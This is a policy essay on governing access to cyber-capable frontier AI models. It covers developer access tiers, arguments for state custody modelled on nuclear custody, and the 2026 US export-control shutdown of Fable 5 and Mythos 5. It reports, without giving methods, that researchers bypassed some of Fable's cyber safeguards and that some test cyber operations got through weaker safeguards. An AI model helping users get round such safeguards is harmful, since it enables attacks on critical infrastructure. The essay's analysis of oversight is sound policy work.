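On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners based on the harm a successful attack on them would do, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity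 agency, ENISA, also received access.

Even after this extension, Glasswing had only roughly 200 members. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the project included at most about one in a thousand of them.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, which had given other vetted security teams looser safeguards on less powerful models. The merged programme has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members moved into the highest, Specialized Access. Pogorelec's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they needed no new approval for the models they already used. New applicants for that tier have to show that they are authorised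 to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government, so the first members kept an advantage from having been chosen early.

### Hand-picked partners or published criteria

OpenAI set out a different principle on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to Trusted Access for Cyber. It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time.

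Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, put the point more sharply, telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing Mythos through fear. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was talking about a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but the two companies do disagree about method.

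Anthropic started by asking whose software would cause the most damage if somebody broke into it. OpenAI focused on the user, arguing that risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do, so people who prove their identity and accept monitoring can have more freedom.

Whether limited or broad access protects more people depends partly on where the dangerous flaws are. When the Linux developers repair their code, everyone who installs the update benefits, so giving access to a short list of partners can achieve a lot. But if a hospital has a badly configured server, only the hospital, or someone working for it, is likely to find the problem, so defending against that kind of weakness requires giving access to many more users.

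The two methods also have different weaknesses. An identity check establishes who the applicant is but provides little evidence of what they intend to do, and a programme with thousands of members has more accounts for criminals to steal. Choosing a few large partners reduces the number of accounts, though each is a more attractive target. This method also relies on the company's staff to know which organisations matter, including in countries where they have few contacts.

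In practice, the companies' approaches to access differed less than their statements suggested. OpenAI's April promise of broad access applied mostly to existing models with looser safeguards. OpenAI gave the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Government staff had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

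OpenAI became more selective as its models improved. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in May the company offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a source described as roughly equal to Mythos, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber also went first to a small number of approved customers.

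Anthropic instead widened access. In June it released Fable 5 to the general public. In October it opened the lowest tier of its verification programme to individuals and published what applicants to each tier must provide. It aims to decide on lowest-tier applications within two days.

By the end of 2026, both companies used published requirements to grant broad access and selected users more closely for their most permissive models. IAPS's theory, which ties the number of users to the power of the model, predicts this pattern. The companies still differ on individuals who do offensive testing. Anthropic excludes them from its upper two tiers, while OpenAI makes some exceptions for them in Daybreak Red.

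That exclusion matters because the lowest tier allows much less. Pogorelec reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. With ordinary safeguards, Anthropic's systems blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With the lowest tier's safeguards, they still blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.

Published criteria can also favour established firms over talented newcomers. For the middle tier, a security firm can qualify by showing a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have registered its business at least a year earlier, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show evidence of recent work. Even then, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that meeting the description does not guarantee approval. These rules are still easier to challenge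 than a private choice of partners, because a rejected firm can at least see what it lacked.

### Objections to private selection

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access may be able to find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot match. The developer's choice of who gets access can therefore affect which vendors succeed and how well their customers can defend themselves.

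Anthropic's standard for choosing Glasswing partners, the number of people an attack on them could harm, is sensible. But Anthropic chose the standard and made the estimates itself. The standard also favours large international suppliers over, say, the only hospital in a small country, where an attack would hurt fewer people but might hurt them very badly.

Anthropic's main reply is that people can benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users can steer the model with their own instructions. A user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. From August, business customers could therefore use Claude Security, which has Mythos 5 scan code they own and returns findings and proposed fixes.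 Anthropic was also working with partners to build the model into security tools that hospitals and utilities already use.

It created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. In October it added free, regular scans by its strongest models.

This reply deals with much of the problem of unequal protection, since a hospital needs the repair more than the model. It does less about unequal power, because Anthropic still decides which companies may build products on Mythos, and researchers who need to direct the model themselves get little from a finished report. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged in October, when it announced a new programme for defenders of critical infrastructure, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

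Critics also point to the developers' financial interest in selective access. Axios observed that it lets both companies earn revenue from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both were considering going public. Most of Anthropic's support for Glasswing came as credits for its own product, which probably cost the company less than their face value and give partners a reason to build their work around Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also ran cloud services through which members could use the model.

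None of this proves that Anthropic chose its partners for profit. Any list of companies that maintain critical software would include those three, and selling Mythos Preview to everyone would probably have brought in more money at first. But an outsider can't easily separate commercial motives from security ones, because the large customers a company wants are often the ones whose software matters most.

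The release of Fable 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such decisions. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the robust safeguards needed for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. It announced Fable 5 on 9 June. The two positions can be consistent. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it may have given up some precision, since Fable's safeguards were deliberately broad and sent some legitimate security work to a weaker model. But Anthropic stood to gain from the release, and it was also the one that decided the safeguards were good enough.

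Applicants whom the developer refuses have little recourse. Under Anthropic's published rules, they can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and can keep using the general models. Anyone who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. But Anthropic also reviews the new application, and the rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

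Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the power to suspend accounts. A lengthy appeal could leave a suspected attacker with access, and a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass the checks next time. These risks justify suspending an account quickly and keeping some reasons secret, but they don't justify ruling out an independent review afterwards.

### A federal programme to widen access

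IAPS supports the developers' programmes but doesn't think they are enough. In their memo for the institute, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the programmes concentrate on giving people models and do too little to help them use the models well. Hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and can't stop them for every repair. If AI finds flaws faster than these organisations can deal with them, attackers may benefit.

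Cost is another barrier. Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes it a poor choice for routine checks across a large network. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want defenders to have access to cheaper models that are good enough for much of the work.

They propose a federal strategy led by the White House. A task force including the intelligence agencies would decide which government systems and critical infrastructure most need help. Officials would then negotiate agreements with developers to give agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators access to both the strongest models and the cheaper ones, now and as new models appeared. The government would also use AI to repair its custom-built software, which Glasswing does not cover.

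The programme would also support the developers' security. A restricted model is a valuable target, and its safety depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner with an account. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the agreements to provide government help in protecting the weights and to set rules for guarding sensitive results, such as lists of flaws in federal networks.

Under this plan, the developers would keep the weights and run the models. The government would gain influence over who gets help first by negotiating with the developers, but a developer could refuse terms it disliked.

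## The case for making the state the custodian

A developer that keeps an AI system's weights can refuse a request from its own government. Supporters of state custody think no private company should be able to refuse when the system can break into well-defended networks. Their arguments concern law, intelligence, security and accountability.

As Lohn noted, only states can claim a legitimate use for offensive cyber operations. A company that breaks into a foreign server commits a crime, but an intelligence agency can be authorized to do so under its own country's law. The US government already has a use for such systems. The Cairo Review's June 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

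Governments also hold the classified intelligence about threats that Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt described. An agency watching a hostile group may know which flaws the group is exploiting. It could direct the model at those flaws first, but might be unable to tell a company why those flaws should come first.

RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to keep out the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the leading US labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Outsiders can't check that claim. Still, a government can arrest spies, threaten the states that send them and run its own agents abroad, none of which a company can do.

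The accountability argument is that voters can remove officials but not chief executives. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that each AI company is headed by one person, whose release decisions could eventually harm millions of people. A government can also come to depend on a company it distrusts. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic early in 2026, but by May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the blacklisting and use the company's new models.

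The security argument bears most directly on custody, because a government could address the concerns behind the other arguments without moving the weights. It can forbid companies from carrying out attacks, share intelligence with cleared staff at a developer, and pass a law giving officials a say in who gets access.

### From a "Manhattan Project" to a "cyber weapon"

Calls for a state project began before Mythos and concerned more general systems. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Artificial general intelligence is AI that is at least as good as people at most intellectual work, and the Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. The commission's stated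 purpose was to win a race with China, which is a different task from guarding the resulting systems.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument that year about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In "The Project", the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

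In 2026 officials and advisers began describing an existing model as a weapon. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Washington he "had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was "some truth to it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An unnamed administration official also called Mythos a "cyber weapon", while accusing Anthropic of "fear tactics" (Axios, 2026, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "separate national security moment" (Futurism, *Myth or Mythos*).

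In these remarks, none of the three asked the government to take the weights, and two were partly complaining about Anthropic's publicity. But the description makes private custody harder to defend. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has "already conceded the central premise behind state control".

The most direct demand for seizure came from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners. The Act, passed in 1950, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety tests, which is a far smaller step than confiscation. The US Constitution also requires just compensation when the government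 takes private property. That sum could be very large, since investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-2026.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI as well as government ownership. He argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management in the name of safety or security. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but this technology could still be an exception.

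### Four forms of state custody

The state could own the system and run it with its own employees. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes doing this if the companies fail financially. Public agencies similar to national laboratories would develop the models, and the computing would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Researchers' pay would follow civil service scales. Schneier and Sanders focus mainly on public benefit, and their hope for "open, transparent" models conflicts with keeping an offensive capability secure.

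*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) deals more directly with the dangers of a single state project. It recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions. One team would measure the risks and a separate team would manage them, so that nobody assessed their own work. The project would also plan for events such as the theft of its weights.

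State ownership removes the company's veto, but it may drive away the project's best people. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the government could take over a laboratory more easily. A nationalised laboratory that lost its leading researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

At the US nuclear laboratories, the government owns the site and the weapons, and a contractor employs the scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos on these terms for about six decades. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer's engineers would work on the weights inside a secure government building. The government could replace the contractor without moving the weights, though it would still depend on people who understood the model. This arrangement suits a specialised cyber model better than a general one that millions of customers use every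 day.

A third possibility is to encrypt the weights and split the decryption key between the company and a public agency, so that a computer could load the model only when both agreed. This would prevent the company from secretly running a version without safeguards and the agency from seizing a working model. However, the company could still copy the weights during training, when they are unencrypted. The split key also controls only whether the model starts, so someone still has to control what users ask it to do.

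The Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States placed in allied countries around 1960 needed keys from both the American and host governments to launch. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the department accepted that two keys gave joint control of the missile system, but maintained that the United States alone possessed the warhead, because the American custodian could prevent a launch. A two-key agreement for AI would need to say who may copy, change or delete the weights as well as who may start the model.

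The company can also keep the weights while the state approves the users. This is the form the United States has tried. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Under this arrangement the government needs no data centre and pays no compensation, but it gains no direct protection against theft or misuse by the company.

Government approval does not guarantee accountability either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing customers with "No law. No process. No oversight." *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse rejected users have.

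A government that approves access may also have its own interests as a customer. That spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House was concerned about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without worsening service to federal agencies, including the NSA.

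The Cairo Review expects Washington to move through these lighter controls before it considers a takeover. The government would first demand information about models, then approve some uses, then bring selected models into secure facilities. This could happen faster in a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous model that officials learned about too late.

### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

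The United States has transferred custody of a dangerous capability before. In July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an Army general signed a receipt for the plutonium, and custody passed from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army.

After the Second World War, Congress took the atomic weapons programme away from the Army. It rejected a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board and run the programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilians, to develop, make and keep the weapons. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, and a liaison committee represented the armed forces. Supporters thought that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, and that people directly responsible to the president should control such a powerful weapon. The president could still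 order the commission to hand weapons to the military.

The armed forces soon objected. They wanted immediate access in an emergency, and argued that crews could not rely on a bomb they had never handled, assembled or repaired. A 1948 memorandum warned of confusion wherever "a single function is to be controlled by two masters". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain, and that inspecting them helped his staff improve the designs. In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, President Truman refused to transfer the stockpile, in part because of the close connection between custody and research.

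Bradbury's reply resembles the AI developers' argument from knowledge. In the nuclear case, that argument weakened as the military learned to do the work. By 1950 one storage site had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded the weapons and did much of the maintenance. The commission still had legal custody, but it could not have run the site alone.

Truman and Eisenhower then transferred the weapons in stages, and President Johnson completed the process:

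| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The military took the non-nuclear parts of some bombs to Britain, Guam and an aircraft carrier; the commission kept the nuclear parts in the United States | Bombers could strike sooner, while no overseas base had a complete weapon |
| 1951 | Truman gave the military a small number of nuclear parts, which went to Guam | Forces there no longer had to wait for a delivery in a crisis |
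| 1952–53 | The military gained custody of weapons abroad in principle, then received nuclear parts to match those bombs already on ships and at bases where the US needed no foreign consent | The same delay elsewhere |
| 1956 | Finished weapons would pass to the military automatically when a commander declared a defence emergency | A 1955 exercise had revealed serious delays in authorising transfers |
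| 1959 | The military gained custody of all weapons at its bases, including those above 600 kilotons, which the commission had kept | Civilian custody had complicated loading and transport |
| 1967 | The military received the last finished weapons | Missiles in silos and submarines had to be ready within minutes |

The growth of the stockpile also made civilian custody harder. In April 1947 the commission's chairman told a shocked Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. By 1959 the country had more than 12,000.

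### Permissive action links

Transferring the weapons solved the military's readiness problem, but the president now had to trust the people holding them. The risk was greatest in Europe, where US weapons sat on allied aircraft under American guard. Officials said the United States kept custody as long as no one could take a weapon without permission except by force. Representative Chet Holifield, of the joint committee, accepted that guarding an aircraft on the ground was almost equal to guarding a storage bunker, but said the United States had given up possession once the aircraft took off.

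Holifield led a subcommittee to inspect the European sites in late 1960. It reported serious doubts about whether the arrangements complied with the law, and recommended fitting every weapon there with a permissive action link, a lock that stops the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy halted further dispersals of weapons to allies in Europe until plans for the locks were under way.

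Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands, including those of US forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) attaches advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four aims in order of difficulty:

- Stop a mentally disturbed individual from firing a weapon.
- Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
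- Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle.
- Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably give decisive protection against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not guarantee that a captured weapon would stay unusable, because captors might bypass the lock. Such a guarantee would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

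Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles were to have an electromechanical lock with a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to explode. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, the plugs would go into safes designed to destroy their contents.

A distant headquarters could keep the code while soldiers kept the complete weapon beside its aircraft. In an emergency, headquarters could release the code to the American custodian on the spot, who would then be as ready to act as before. The lock therefore let the military possess the weapon without automatically having permission to use it, though how much control the lock gave depended on who held the code.

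### What carries over to AI

Nuclear custody relied on scarce, countable objects. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and if someone steals that material, an inspector can find that it is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not rule out theft. Capture, which Wiesner's locks could not fully guard against, is also a bigger problem for AI because a copy of the decrypted weights has no lock at all.

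State ownership would not eliminate the risk of espionage. The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, yet one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A government can provide better counter-intelligence than a company, but putting several leading models in one project would give a spy more to steal in one place.

A deeper difference is that models have civilian uses. A warhead can deter without leaving its bunker, but a model has to run before it can repair anything, and the model that builds exploits also writes ordinary software. A state that took the weights would have to serve all the businesses and defenders that relied on the model, or leave them worse off. The commission also held the world's only stockpile in 1946, whereas by May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos, so taking one company's weights would not have given the government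 a monopoly.

Separating possession from permission still works as long as the weights are guarded. A company could run a model while an agency held part of the key to its least restricted version, or a government could host a model that only the developer could alter. Storing the key apart from the weights is like storing a bomb's arming plug apart from the bomb. Two-person rules also carry over, because requiring two people to approve copying the weights or removing safeguards doesn't depend on the weights being scarce.

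The nuclear record also shows the risk of relying on legal custody alone. Holifield's subcommittee found that the executive branch had made many arrangements with allies without telling Congress or getting its approval. A legislature that put AI weights in civilian hands would need regular reports on who ran the model, because the named custodian might have little practical control.

Public custody of nuclear weapons also did not prevent the concentration of power. Gibbons notes that the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority, and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Moving AI weights from a company to the state could likewise replace one person's decision with another's, unless the law required a second official to agree.

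## How the US government came to decide access in 2026

Between June and December 2026 the US government gained a say in who could use the strongest American models, while the developers kept the weights. Officials relied on an executive order, a private letter to one company and a series of requests. Congress passed no law giving the government that role. No other government had yet tried to control access on this scale without taking custody.

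### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the order had been delayed for weeks by arguments inside the administration over how strict and how compulsory the new system should be. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary system.

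Officials had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count.

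In the same 60 days, officials had to design a framework that developers could choose to join. Under it, a developer would be able to:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get early access.

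The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners before the public can use it, and gives no criteria for choosing them beyond the general aims of secure innovation and safer critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers had found it hard to reach these small defenders through their own programmes.

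The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause does not affect the powers officials have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's cyber safeguards.

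At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of users as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone.

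The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the letter. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks called the export control a last resort. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It later found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report.

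How much that finding matters depends on the reason for controlling a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's evidence is close to decisive under the first test, because blocking Fable would deny attackers very little, but it is irrelevant under the second. A government might prefer the second test because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Officials could also argue that Fable contained much greater abilities than the ones in Amazon's report, and that on 12 June they couldn't know whether someone would find a wider bypass. But applying the second test consistently would have meant looking at other models too, and Rozenshtein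 notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities.

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed off for a few more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. This made sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

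On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department had shut down a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

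As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, without saying what would count as either.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. When officials and Anthropic argued in June about whether a weakness was serious, they had no agreed measure of severity.

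### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company can usually check published rules to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. BIS had sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products going to China, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

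Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision fits poorly with a rule that also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

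The first provision raises the question of whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked this in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He was speaking about "is informed" letters in general, so his answer does not settle whether the Act's process should have applied in this case.

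Even a letter issued under the right procedure can only regulate an export. Sending an item to another country is an export, but US law also recognises a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. If a Californian chip company shows restricted designs to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to France.

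Whether a foreigner who uses Fable receives a deemed export depends on what the controlled technology is. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| What the government might be controlling | Whom this would affect | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them | Customers never receive the weights, so this cannot justify cutting them off |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Foreign users who get such answers | A ban on all use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters are inadequate, which the company disputes |
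| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software |

Commerce chose the broadest of these. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that choice is also legally doubtful. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to control such access.

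The government could reply that foreign users could acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation. In distillation, they would send the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make ordinary use of a model a controlled release. The comparison would be weaker if distillation turned out to be much easier than reconstructing source code.

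The government could also argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using certain items. A detailed attack plan might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop.

Writing before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. The Harvard Law Review essay, written afterwards, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

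No court settled whether the directive was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. Anthropic did not take part in the case. Legion dropped it once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The shutdown had lasted 18 days, and a future one of similar length could also end before a judge rules.

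### The GPT-5.6 preview

The administration intervened earlier and less formally with OpenAI. While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

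OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 organisations. In its announcement, it called them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which leaves unclear whether the government had chosen or approved them. Altman told employees that OpenAI had made clear to officials that this was "not our preferred long term model".

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed in July, about two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

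The official was formally right, since no rule obliged OpenAI to wait. But in June the administration had forced a competitor's model off the market after asking the company to act and, according to Sacks, being refused. OpenAI had good reason to think that saying no would hurt its business. Kessler made that risk clearer at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

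### Gold Eagle and the trusted partner list

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, run it with companies that volunteer.

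When many organisations scan the same code, they find the same flaws, and its maintainers have to sort through all the reports. AI has made this problem worse. According to the White House (2026), the Gold Eagle clearinghouse will reduce duplicate scanning, decide which flaws matter most and send defenders information they can act on. It had already started to take in and rank vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement.

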